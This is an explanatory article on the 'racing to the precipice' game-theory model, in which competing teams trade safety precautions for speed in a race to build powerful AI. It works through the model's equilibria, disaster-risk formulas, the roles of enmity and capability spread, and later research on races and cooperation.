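# The racing-to-the-precipice model of AI development

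## The game and its assumptions

The racing-to-the-precipice model is a small game theory model of a race to build the first powerful artificial intelligence. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In the model, several teams compete, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions, but a careless winner may cause a disaster for all of them. The model is a tool for working out how much safety the teams will give up, and whether they give up more when they are more hostile to one another, more numerous, closer in ability or better informed.

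Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University. Other writers had already argued that the first true AIs would probably be extremely powerful and could be dangerous without careful control. Armstrong and his colleagues assumed some probability of disaster, which rises as a team skimps on precautions, and asked how competition affects it. The mathematics is not specific to AI, and they noted that it applies to other technology races in which the first to arrive gains a large advantage.

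Bostrom included a version of the model in the book *Superintelligence* the following year, describing a team's performance as its capability, including luck, minus a penalty for its safety precautions. *Superintelligence 28* (2015), a post for an online reading group on the book, corrects this description. If precautions were only a penalty, no team would take any, even without rivals. The winner has to gain something from having been careful, as it does in the 2013 report. The work was then published as a journal article, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), in *AI and Society*, and later researchers mostly cite that version. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists it among the models of AI competition that its economic analysis builds on.

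### The rules

The game has n teams, which could be companies, laboratories or states. Each team starts with a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit μ. Every value in that range is equally likely, and each team's draw is independent of the others. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes capability as the speed at which a team could develop the technology without safety precautions, given its talent, money and other resources.

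Each team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). If the team wins, s is also the chance that its AI will cause no disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.

Precautions slow a team down because they take time. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives an example from the Manhattan Project. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the US government to delay the work to allow more calculations and tests. These checks would have reduced the risk but delayed the project when the government did not know how far Germany had got.

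Because full safety lowers a team's score by one point, μ measures how large the differences in capability can be relative to that point. If μ is 0.1, the weakest possible team can overtake the strongest by giving up a little more than a tenth of its safety, provided the strongest does not respond. If μ is 10, a team that abandons every precaution gains only one point in a field where capabilities may differ by several, so it will usually have endangered everyone without changing who wins.

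Once there is a winner, its safety level settles what happens. With probability s its AI works as intended. With probability 1 − s there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues attach these values to the results:

- A team whose own AI succeeds gets 1.
- A team whose rival's AI succeeds gets 1 − e.
- In a disaster every team gets 0.

Enmity, e, runs from 0 to 1. At e = 0, a team does not mind who builds the AI as long as it works, while at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Intermediate values can be read as fractions, so in an example from Bova and colleagues, e = 0.4 means another team's victory is 40 per cent as bad as a disaster.

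The expected value of winning is therefore s, and the expected value of losing is 1 − e times the winner's s. A team that cuts its safety is more likely to win, but it also makes winning less valuable. Unless e = 1, when losing is worth nothing, a team also cares how careful its rivals are, because the value of losing depends on the winner's safety.

### Two teams, with numbers

In this example, teams A and B have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and their enmity is 0.5. Both teams know all three values. The figures that follow are calculations from the published payoffs.

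Suppose both teams start out fairly careful, with safety at 0.9. A's score is 0 and B's is −0.3, so A wins. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent. A can expect a payoff of 0.9, and B half that, 0.45.

B can do better by cutting its safety to 0.55 while A's stays the same. B's score then rises to 0.05 and it wins. The chance of disaster increases to 45 per cent, but B's expected payoff still goes up, from 0.45 to 0.55, because B now gets the whole prize if disaster is avoided. A's expected payoff falls to 0.275. B had to cut its safety deeply because it started behind, which is why a win by the weaker team is so dangerous in this model.

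A has an obvious reply, which is to trim its own safety and retake the lead. B can then cut again.

| Move | A's safety | B's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start careful | 0.90 | 0.90 | A | 10% | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| B cuts | 0.90 | 0.55 | B | 45% | 0.275 | 0.55 |
| A replies | 0.80 | 0.55 | A | 20% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
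| B cuts again | 0.80 | 0.45 | B | 55% | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| A replies again | 0.70 | 0.45 | A | 30% | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Each move in the table leaves the team that makes it better off, until A's safety has fallen to 0.6. At that point neither team can gain by moving. To win, B would have to lower its safety below 0.3, and winning at that level is worth less than 0.3 to B. Losing to A is worth 0.3, half of A's 0.6, so B keeps its safety where it is. A can't raise its safety either, because B is only slightly behind and would overtake it.

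A wins, as it would have if both teams had stayed at 0.9. But the chance of disaster is now 40 per cent instead of 10, and both teams are worse off. A's expected payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and B's from 0.45 to 0.3. Neither team could have avoided this by holding back on its own.

### Nash equilibrium

The resting point in the example is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. According to the encyclopedia article *Game Theory*, each player's action in a Nash equilibrium is the best one available given what that player believes about the others, and those beliefs are correct. When Armstrong and colleagues write that each team takes the "correct" amount of precautions, they mean the amount that is the best reply to what the rivals are doing, even though it may be terrible for everybody.

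"Racing to the Precipice" suggests that real teams could reach such an equilibrium through a process like the one in the table, but in much finer steps. Each team repeatedly lowers its safety a little in response to the others, until no team has a reason to go further. The paper calls this a ratchet effect, or race to the bottom, and predicts it in races that last for some time. The mathematical model leaves out these successive moves. The teams choose once, and the paper directly calculates how dangerous the equilibrium is.

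### What the teams know

A and B knew each other's capabilities, but real competitors may know much less. Armstrong and colleagues therefore solve the game three times, changing only what the teams know about capability. In all three versions, every team knows the number of teams, the enmity and the range from which capabilities are drawn.

With no information, no team knows any capability, including its own. All the teams are in the same position, so the model is solved for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level. With private information, each team knows its own capability but only the probabilities for the others. Its strategy is then a rule that gives a safety level for every capability it might have, and the solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a version of Nash equilibrium in which players use probabilities for what they don't know. With public information,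 every team knows every capability, and the outcome depends on the gap between the leader and the team in second place.

In a footnote, "Racing to the Precipice" defends the case where a team does not know its own capability, calling it a fair description of AI research at the time. Organisations had a clear enough picture of their resources and knowledge, but they did not know how hard AI would be to build or which routes were most likely to lead there, so they could infer little about their speed from their resources. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard the case as a lower bound on what competitors know, since real states are likely to have at least some understanding of how to build a new technology. That seems the better reading now, because a laboratory that has trained several generations of models has learned something about what its money and chips can do, even if the final steps are still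 unclear.

### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged how much they had simplified. They listed several possible refinements, including fuzzy information about capability and uncertainty about how safe a project really is, but judged the simple version enough for useful insights. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, quoted in *Superintelligence 28*, thought the version in Bostrom's book was probably too simple to fit reality well, partly because safety may not always come at the expense of performance. Brundage saw its main value in testing assumptions and prompting richer models. Researchers have since built several such models, mostly by changing one or more of the following assumptions.

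- Teams choose their safety level once, at the same moment, and never revise it. A reader of *AI arms race*, the forum post that announced the paper, objected that a laboratory's investment in safety may change radically over time, and may rise sharply if its leaders come to believe that their current work is an existential risk. Real teams can also watch their rivals before they act. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study firms that see at once when a competitor stops and can stop too. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the choice is about timing: states decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to reduce its risks.

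- Luck plays no part once the teams have chosen. The highest score wins for certain, even if the lead is a thousandth of a point. Chance enters only beforehand, in the draw of capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a "strong assumption", because research involves luck and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. In their version a higher score improves a team's odds without guaranteeing victory.

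- Only the winner's safety matters. A team that loses can be as reckless as it likes without causing harm. Armstrong and colleagues justify this by definition: if a careless team produces a disastrous AI before the others finish, then that team has won the race. This leaves out harm done by a runner-up, such as an accident in a rival project or a second AI that arrives later and is less safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues also work out a version in which the loser contributes to the risk.

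- Every team feels the same enmity towards every other. Two allied laboratories and a hostile state cannot appear in the same race with their actual feelings about one another. The authors mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement. They also stop at e = 1, and so exclude teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph.

- Budgets are fixed. A team cannot raise more money, buy more chips or hire more researchers in response to the race, and its only decision is how much speed to trade for safety. Later economic models open up this choice. Gan has each laboratory divide its computing power between serving customers, research on capability and research on safety, though the safety share stays fixed while the laboratory decides how fast to go. Jensen and colleagues, in a 2023 study that Gan cites, examine the price of computing power and subsidies for safety.

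- A disaster is equally bad for every team. The team that caused it and the teams that lost to it all get 0. For human extinction this is hard to dispute. Bova and colleagues point out that the model can also cover lesser disasters from which society eventually recovers, such as widespread damage to critical infrastructure, provided the firms all suffer equally, as they might if the accident led to a complete ban on the technology. It fits less well where the damage would be local, or where one competitor could expect to come through it better than the rest. People outside the race have no payoff at all in the game, so a team counts the harm to them only as far as its own view of a disaster already includes it.

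## How teams choose their safety level in equilibrium

A team that lowers its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but winning becomes a little less valuable. Armstrong and colleagues look for the safety level at which these two effects balance.

A team benefits from cutting safety when the cut turns a narrow defeat into a narrow victory. Suppose the team and the rival it overtakes both have safety s, and enmity is e. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to that rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the team gains s × e by winning instead. If safety is 0.8 and enmity is 0.5, each extra victory is worth 0.4. If safety is only 0.2, it is worth 0.1. Teams therefore have less to gain from further cuts as everyone's safety falls, which is why the race can stop before safety reaches zero.

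Trimming safety hurts the team in the races it would have won anyway. It adds a risk of ε to each of those races with no benefit, so the expected loss is ε times the team's chance of winning.

The remaining quantity is the chance that a small cut in safety changes the winner. It depends on what the teams know, so it has to be worked out separately for each case. The formulas below require e to be above 0, as do Emery-Xu and colleagues.

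### No information

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams pick the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by ε while the others stay at s, its score rises by ε, so the cut changes who wins only if that team would otherwise have lost by less than ε.

With two teams, this means that the rival's capability lies in a strip of width ε just above the team's own. Capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length μ, so the chance of this is ε/μ. (The strip can run off the top of the range, but the correction is of the order of ε² and vanishes for small cuts.)

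With more teams the chance is still ε/μ, which is less obvious. Each extra rival adds a chance that somebody is just ahead, but also a chance that somebody else is further ahead, in which case the cut achieves nothing. When capabilities are spread evenly, these effects cancel exactly. The balance is then:

- gain from the cut: (ε/μ) × s × e
- cost of the cut: ε × (1/n)

Setting them equal and cancelling ε gives se/μ = 1/n, and so

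**s = μ/(en)**

If all the teams shared a safety level above the equilibrium, each would want to cut its own, and if they shared a lower one, each would want to be more careful. Safety cannot go above 1, so all the teams choose full safety whenever μ is at least en. Two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 choose a safety level of 0.5, while five teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 choose 0.2.

This argument covers only tiny cuts in safety. A team might lose from a small cut but gain from a large one that made victory almost certain, in which case the solution would not be an equilibrium. The following calculation tests this for two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, where the rival keeps its safety level at 0.5.

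| Team's own safety | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 87.5% | 0.250 |
| 0.40 | 68% | 0.352 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.375 |
| 0.60 | 32% | 0.362 |
| 0.75 | 12.5% | 0.313 |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0.250 |

The payoff peaks at 0.5 and falls on both sides. Each further cut in safety raises the team's chance of winning, but the added chance is worth less than the one before, because the team would be winning with a more dangerous AI. The expected loss from each further cut also grows, because the team wins more often.

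This result does not depend on the numbers chosen. Let t be the size of the change in safety as a fraction of μ. In a two-team race, a team that cuts safety wins with probability 1/2 + t − t²/2, so its expected payoff changes by −μt²(5/4 − t/2). An increase in safety changes the payoff by −μt²(3/4 − t/2). Both changes are negative for 0 < t ≤ 1. Beyond t = 1, a bigger cut adds risk when the team is already certain to win, and a bigger increase leaves the team certain to lose. The same check works for any number of teams, and also where safety has reached 1. So when the formula gives zero risk, the zero is exact within the model and does not come from ignoring large cuts.

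### Private information

A team that knows its own capability x can set its safety level according to a rule s(x). In a symmetric equilibrium, all teams follow the same rule but usually choose different safety levels because their capabilities differ.

The derivation depends on the claim that the most capable team always wins. For this to hold, the score x − s(x) must rise with x, so that a stronger team never loses its whole advantage by taking extra precautions. Armstrong and colleagues assume this, arguing briefly that if more capability meant a lower chance of winning, a team would voluntarily destroy some of its capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove the claim for their two-state version. A more capable team can reach any given score with more safety, so winning at that score is worth more to it than to a weaker team, and it has more reason to aim for a high score.

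A team with capability x therefore wins when all n − 1 rivals have less than x, which happens with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

If this team cuts its safety by ε, its score rises by ε. It may then overtake rivals who are more than ε ahead of it in capability, because those rivals use part of their advantage for extra safety. If safety rises with capability at the rate s′(x), scores rise with capability at a rate of only 1 − s′(x), so a gain of ε in score is equivalent to a gain of ε/(1 − s′(x)) in capability. For instance, if teams turn two-thirds of any extra capability into safety, a team that cuts its safety by ε overtakes every rival who is up to 3ε more capable.

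The chance that the strongest rival falls in this strip is the width of the strip times (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/μⁿ⁻¹, the probability per unit of capability that the best of the n − 1 rivals is at x. The two sides are:

- gain from the cut: ε × s(x) × e × (n − 1)xⁿ⁻² / [(1 − s′(x))μⁿ⁻¹]
- cost of the cut: ε × xⁿ⁻¹/μⁿ⁻¹

Most of this cancels when the two are equal, leaving

e(n − 1)s(x) = x(1 − s′(x))

The simplest rule to try is one in which safety is a fixed multiple of capability, s(x) = kx. Then s′(x) = k, and the equation becomes e(n − 1)k = 1 − k. Solving for k gives

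**s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)**

and again a team chooses 1 if the formula would give more. The equation has other solutions, but they send safety towards plus or minus infinity as capability approaches zero, which no choice between 0 and 1 can match.

With two teams and e = 0.5, the divisor is 1.5, so each team sets its safety at two-thirds of its capability. A team with capability 0.9 chooses safety 0.6, and a team with capability 0.3 chooses 0.2. Their scores are a third of their capabilities, 0.3 and 0.1, so the stronger team wins, as the derivation assumed. The weaker team takes the greater risk because it expects to lose most races, and cutting safety hurts it only in the few it would have won anyway.

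The rule does not depend on the spread, μ. The spread affects how common strong and weak teams are, but a team that already knows its own capability weighs a narrow victory against an ordinary one, and changing μ scales the chances of both by the same factor.

A team also cannot gain by making a large change to its safety level. Suppose a team with capability x chooses the safety level that gives it the score of a team with capability z. As long as its safety is below the cap, the benefit of raising z slightly is proportional to x − z. This is positive when z is below x and negative when z is above x, so the team does best by choosing the score that matches its own capability.

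At e = 1, choosing a safety level is equivalent to bidding in a first-price sealed-bid auction, where each bidder submits one secret bid and the highest bidder wins and pays that bid. Capability corresponds to what the item is worth to the bidder, the score to the bid, and safety to the value the winner keeps after paying. If the valuations of n bidders are spread evenly from zero, each bids (n − 1)/n of its valuation and keeps 1/n if it wins. The formula likewise gives s(x) = x/n. When enmity is lower, losing is less painful, so teams put a smaller share of their capability into their score and keep more of it as safety.

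### Public information

When all capabilities are known, teams don't need to assign probabilities to their rivals' capabilities. The leader is the most capable team, and Δ is the gap between its capability and the second most capable team's.

If the leader's safety is s, the second team can equal its score by choosing s − Δ. To win, it has to go a little lower still, so victory is worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. Undercutting pays only if

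s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as es > Δ

The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/e before the second team has any reason to undercut it. Going higher would cost it the race, and going lower would give up safety that it could have kept. So

**leader's safety = Δ/e**

or 1 if the gap is at least as large as e. In the earlier example of A and B, the gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5 give A a safety level of 0.6, which is where the successive cuts stopped.

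The second team cannot win in equilibrium. If it were winning at some safety level, the leader could match its score with Δ more safety (or with full safety, if that would exceed 1), and would prefer winning that way to losing. Teams in third place and below are even further behind the leader, so they cannot gain from undercutting its safety level if the second team cannot.

Armstrong and colleagues give only the leader's safety, but the second team's choice matters as well. If it held back with a much lower score, the leader could safely take more precautions, and the second team would then want to undercut after all. It has to stay right behind the leader, with the same score. Its safety is then Δ/e − Δ, or

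**second team's safety = (1 − e)Δ/e**

Emery-Xu and colleagues state this choice explicitly and give the payoffs, which are Δ/e for the leader and (1 − e)Δ/e for the second team. The second team's payoff equals its safety level because it is indifferent between winning with that safety and losing to the leader. In the example, both are 0.3 for B. Where the gap is larger than e, Emery-Xu and colleagues set the second team's safety at 1 − e, although its exact choice there makes no difference in a race without luck.

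Because the scores are equal, the game needs a rule for ties, which is that **the leader wins ties**. If a coin toss settled them, the leader, A, would want to lower its safety slightly to be sure of winning. Any reduction would be enough, but a smaller one would always leave its AI safer, so A would have no best choice and the game would have no exact equilibrium. Giving ties to the leader removes this technical problem. In practice, the rule represents a leader that stays very slightly ahead.

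The rule leaves other equilibria in place. Suppose A's safety is 0.4 and B's is 0.1, so that both scores are 0.5. A can't become more careful without losing the race. B gets 0.2 from losing, which is better than winning with safety below 0.1, and it gains nothing by raising its safety while it is losing. Neither team can do better by changing its safety alone, yet the chance of disaster is 60 per cent instead of 40. More generally, when the gap Δ is smaller than e, the leader's safety can be anywhere from Δ to Δ/e, provided the second team's safety is exactly Δ lower. This range shrinks to a single point only at e = 1.

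The published solution is thus the safest of several equilibria, and there are good reasons to select it. Both teams do better in it than in the others, and teams that start out careful and cut safety in small steps reach it first. In the more reckless equilibria, B also has to pursue A so closely that it would regret catching up. When Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race, they find a single equilibrium that approaches this one as the luck disappears. Even so, two teams that began with low safety and distrusted each other could stay at a more dangerous level than the formula gives, without either making a mistake.

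A's safety level depends only on its own capability when capabilities are private, but on its lead over B when they are public. Suppose e = 0.5 and A's capability is 0.9. With private information, A chooses safety of 0.6 whatever B's capability is. With public information, A chooses safety of only 0.2 if B's capability is 0.8, because the gap is 0.1. If B's capability is 0.3, the gap is 0.6 and A chooses full safety.

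### The average risk of disaster

For any given set of capabilities, these strategies determine the chance of disaster. Disaster risk in the model is the average of that chance over all the capabilities the teams might have drawn. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe it as the risk facing a neutral third party who cannot ask the states how capable they are.

With no information, every team has the same safety level in every race, so the risk can be calculated without averaging. It is 1 − μ/(en) when μ is less than en, and 0 otherwise.

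With private information, the winner is the most capable of the n teams. All n capabilities fall below x with probability (x/μ)ⁿ, so the winner's capability averages nμ/(n + 1). If μ is less than en − e + 1, no team is capable enough to choose full safety, so the winner's average safety is its average capability divided by en − e + 1. The risk is 1 minus this average safety.

When the maximum capability μ exceeds en − e + 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them, only winners with capability below en − e + 1 pose any danger. The probability of such a winner is ((en − e + 1)/μ)ⁿ. In these races, the winner's safety level averages n/(n + 1), so the average risk of disaster is 1/(n + 1). Multiplying this average risk by the probability of such a winner gives an overall risk of ((en − e + 1)/μ)ⁿ/(n + 1).

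With public information, the average is taken over Δ, the capability gap between the top two teams. This gap is larger than d with probability ((μ − d)/μ)ⁿ, because n capabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and μ divide that range into n + 1 intervals that all have the same distribution. The gap between the top two teams therefore has the same distribution as the interval between zero and the weakest team, which is longer than d when all n teams have capabilities above d. The average gap is μ/(n + 1). If μ is less than e, every gap is too small for full safety, and the leader's average safety is μ/((n + 1)e).

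If μ is e or more, some gaps exceed e, and dividing them by e would give the leader a safety level above 1, so the excess must be subtracted from the average. A gap exceeds e with probability ((μ − e)/μ)ⁿ, and the excess is then (μ − e)/(n + 1) on average. Multiplying these and dividing by e gives the extra term in the last formula of the table.

| Information | Spread at which the formula changes | Risk below that spread | Risk at or above it |
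|---|---|---|---|
| None | μ = en | 1 − μ/(en) | 0 |
| Private | μ = en − e + 1 | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Public | μ = e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

Armstrong and colleagues published these formulas, and Bova and colleagues restate the public-information pair. In every row, the two expressions have the same value at the changeover, so the risk never jumps as the spread increases.

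Two teams with e = 0.5 and μ = 1 provide a check that can be done by hand:

- With no information, en is 1. The spread just reaches it, so both teams choose full safety and the risk is 0. At μ = 0.9 it would be 10 per cent.
- With private information, the winner's capability averages 2/3. Safety is two-thirds of capability, so it averages 4/9, and the risk is 5/9, or about 56 per cent.
- With public information, the average gap is 1/3. Dividing by e gives 2/3. But the gap exceeds 0.5 in a quarter of races, by 1/6 on average, so the correction is 1/4 × 1/6 ÷ 0.5, or 1/12. Average safety is then 7/12, and the risk is 5/12, or about 42 per cent.

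This example uses only one expression from each row. Keeping two teams and the same enmity but changing the spread brings in the others, and gives these calculated risks:

| Spread, μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 82% | 73% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

Private information is the most dangerous case in the first two rows, and public information is the most dangerous in the last. This is because under private information the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, whereas under public information two strong teams close in capability are enough to produce a reckless winner.

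## How enmity and the spread of capability change the risk

More enmity never makes the race safer, and a wider spread of capability never makes it more dangerous. The winner's safety is μ/(en) with no information, the winner's capability divided by en − e + 1 with private information, and the gap Δ divided by e with public information, capped at 1 in each case. Every capability and gap grows in proportion to μ, so raising μ increases each numerator, while raising e increases each denominator. A higher μ therefore raises the winner's safety and a higher e lowers it, except where the cap keeps it at 1. This holds for every set of capabilities the teams might draw, so it also holds for the average risk.

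These are the calculated risks of disaster for two and five teams:

| Teams | Enmity | Information | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | None | 75% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | Private | 83% | 67% | 33% | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | Public | 83% | 67% | 42% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.5 | None | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Private | 78% | 56% | 19% | 3% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Public | 67% | 42% | 23% | 10% |
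| 5 | 1 | None | 90% | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | Private | 92% | 83% | 67% | 17% |
| 5 | 1 | Public | 92% | 83% | 67% | 39% |
| 5 | 0.5 | None | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | Private | 86% | 72% | 44% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.5 | Public | 83% | 67% | 45% | 22% |

The point at which teams choose full safety is a condition on μ, on a team's own capability or on the leader's lead, depending on what they know:

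| Full safety when | 2 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information: μ is at least | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Private: the team's own capability is at least | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Public: the leader's lead is at least | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The risk can reach zero only in the no-information case. With private or public information, some random draws of capability still produce a weak winner or two closely matched teams, however wide the spread.

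When teams have either no information or public information, halving enmity has exactly the same effect on risk as doubling the spread of capability. For two teams with public information, e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk is 67 per cent, and either change lowers it to 42 per cent.

Lower enmity reduces the risk much less under private information. For two teams with μ = 0.5, the risk is 83 per cent at e = 1 and still about 67 per cent when e is barely above zero. At that point the teams hardly mind losing and turn nearly all their capability into safety, so their scores are almost equal. A team that became slightly more careful would fall behind much weaker and more reckless rivals. It would be happy to lose to a careful team, but not to a reckless one. This result depends on the rule that even the smallest lead guarantees a win.

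Later models support the result on enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model adds luck, find that safety falls as enmity rises in all three information cases. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where two states decide when to deploy a technology, most factors can raise or lower the risk, but more enmity raises it whenever enmity has an effect. In the paper's example, the United States has a new weapon, and Russia might give up safety to catch up, but Britain would be unlikely to.

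### What μ measures

Armstrong and colleagues interpret a high μ as meaning that capability largely decides the race and a team gains very little by skimping on precautions. Bova and colleagues describe μ as the average difficulty of developing the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. That description can mislead because, when capabilities run from 0 to μ, their average and spread rise together, but only the spread affects the outcome.

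If every team's capability rises by 10, every score also rises by 10 and the differences stay the same, so no team has a reason to change its safety level. With private information, the rule would then use how far a team's capability exceeds the weakest possible team's, which is also unchanged. So progress that makes every laboratory faster by the same amount would not make the race safer.

A wider spread of capability lowers the risk because a team that cuts safety by a given amount overtakes fewer rivals. As the spread, μ, approaches zero, even a tiny cut can change the winner, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

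Some experimental evidence suggests that a comfortable lead makes people more careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but it increased their risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players who were ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices than players who were behind.

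The evidence is weak, though. In their planned tests, the researchers found no significant effect of either the size of the risk or players' own attitudes to risk. They examined race position afterwards. Being ahead reduced unsafe choices when both players had just chosen safely, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The gaps between players also came from their own choices, not from differences in ability. Still, the behaviour of the players who fell behind is a useful warning, because real trailing teams may sometimes win.

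### Where enmity comes from

The word "enmity" suggests hatred, but e can be high between teams that have nothing against each other. It depends on how a team values three outcomes: its own success (W), a rival's success (L) and a disaster (D). Putting these on the model's scale from 0 to 1 gives

**e = (W − L)/(W − D)**

Suppose a company values its own success at 100, a rival's success at 30 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity, e, is then 0.7 even if it has no ill feeling towards the rival, because it would lose 70 of the 100 by coming second. Emery-Xu and colleagues define enmity in this way, as the opportunity cost of losing.

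Hostility lowers L further. A state might expect to share in the economic benefits of a rival's AI but fear that the rival would use it to dominate everyone else. If the state values the benefits at 60 and the risk of domination at −50, then L is 10 and e is 0.9.

Enmity also depends on D. If the company in the example thought a disaster was as bad as success was good, D would be −100 and e would fall to 0.35. Convincing a team that a disaster would be worse than it had assumed therefore lowers its enmity, even if its relations with its rivals don't change.

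How much the loser misses out on depends largely on the advantage of being first. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists ways the first company could keep its lead, such as patents, secrecy, scarce talent and customers who find it costly to switch. But it also notes that later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that some researchers think entering later is often better. If so, e could be low without any effort to reduce it.

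Gan shows how far the prize alone can drive a race. In this economic model, three laboratories with no hostility towards one another compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, and share the rest equally. The winner ends up with four times as much as each loser, which corresponds to an e of 0.75. An illustrative scenario assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at racing speed. That chance falls to 12 per cent if arriving early no longer helps to win the prize, and to 6 per cent if a common rule sets the pace for everyone. The difference between 12 and 6 per cent arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds for the group.

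Making the prize smaller also helps. If it were a quarter of the total value, e would be 0.5, and Gan's equations give a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe. (An agreement to share the winnings would work in a similar way.)

#### Enmity above 1

Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity (e) above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, as beyond the scope of their paper. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also excludes this case, arguing that the leaders of two rival states might each rather let the other dominate the world than have both countries annihilated.

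Enmity also stops at 1 for a mathematical reason. Above e = 1, the public-information formula for the second team's safety, (1 − e)Δ/e, gives a negative value, which is impossible. That team has already given up all its safety at e = 1. A calculation for higher values shows that the leader's safety stays at Δ, so further enmity adds no risk in this case. But teams in the game can cause a disaster only by winning, and teams that really preferred a disaster might find other ways to cause one.

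The economist James Miller has argued that investors could behave similarly without hating anyone. In *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, an interview with MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, he compares two plans with the same chance of making a fortune. One would lose the company money if it failed, and the other would destroy humanity. An investor comparing the company with other stocks may favour the destructive plan, because if it fails, no other investment will have done better. Each investor may also think that refusing to invest wouldn't prevent the disaster, since someone else would provide the money.

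Miller, in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), concluded that such incentives could even lead a company to make its software deliberately incompatible with a safer framework. In a comment published with the chapter, the economist Robin Hanson replied that this assumes a single public company building the entire system too quickly for anyone else to react, whereas he expected many companies to make small improvements to parts of a larger system. He also argued that a private company with a controlling owner would probably take such disasters into account. Miller accepted that his argument fails if a sudden leap in AI is sufficiently unlikely. Even then, the argument is a reason not to assume that a company's e reflects how its staff feel about extinction, since investors also influence what the company does.

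### Building trust and sharing discoveries

Armstrong and colleagues thought people could reduce enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Teams that cooperated might also agree to be safer than they would be at the model's equilibrium. Such an agreement would be especially valuable when μ is small, because reducing enmity alone then leaves a great deal of risk. With five teams and μ = 0.5, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 still leaves the risk at 80 per cent or more.

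Askell and colleagues use "trust" to mean a company's confidence that others will do their share of safety work, which is different from low enmity. A company may have that confidence and still badly want to win, in which case e stays high. But this kind of trust makes agreements easier, and it can grow, since a company that shows trust tends to receive more in return. Askell and colleagues also cite OpenAI's 2018 pledge to stop competing with, and start helping, a careful project that came close to building human-level AI first. A company that honoured such a pledge would be treating a rival's success as nearly as good as its own, which is what a low e means.

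Sharing discoveries is more complicated, because it can reduce the spread of capability as well as enmity. Suppose two teams start with e = 1 and μ = 1, and sharing halves both. The risk stays at 50 per cent with no information and at 67 per cent with public information, but with private information it rises from 67 to 78 per cent. Sharing makes the teams mind losing less, but it also brings them closer in capability, so each can gain more by cutting safety.

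Gan's result is more hopeful because laboratories in that model share continuously. If every laboratory publishes each finding about capability immediately, a laboratory that speeds up also speeds up its rivals, so it can't get ahead and has no reason to race. Each laboratory then bears the full danger of its own research, and all of them slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Gan notes that real publication would fall short of this, because delays would give the publishing laboratory a head start, some research would stay private, and foreign rivals would read the findings too. Occasional sharing may therefore only narrow the gap between laboratories without removing their reason to race.

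States could also attach conditions to what they share. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies pacts in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader gives it other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, depending on how far apart the rivals are.

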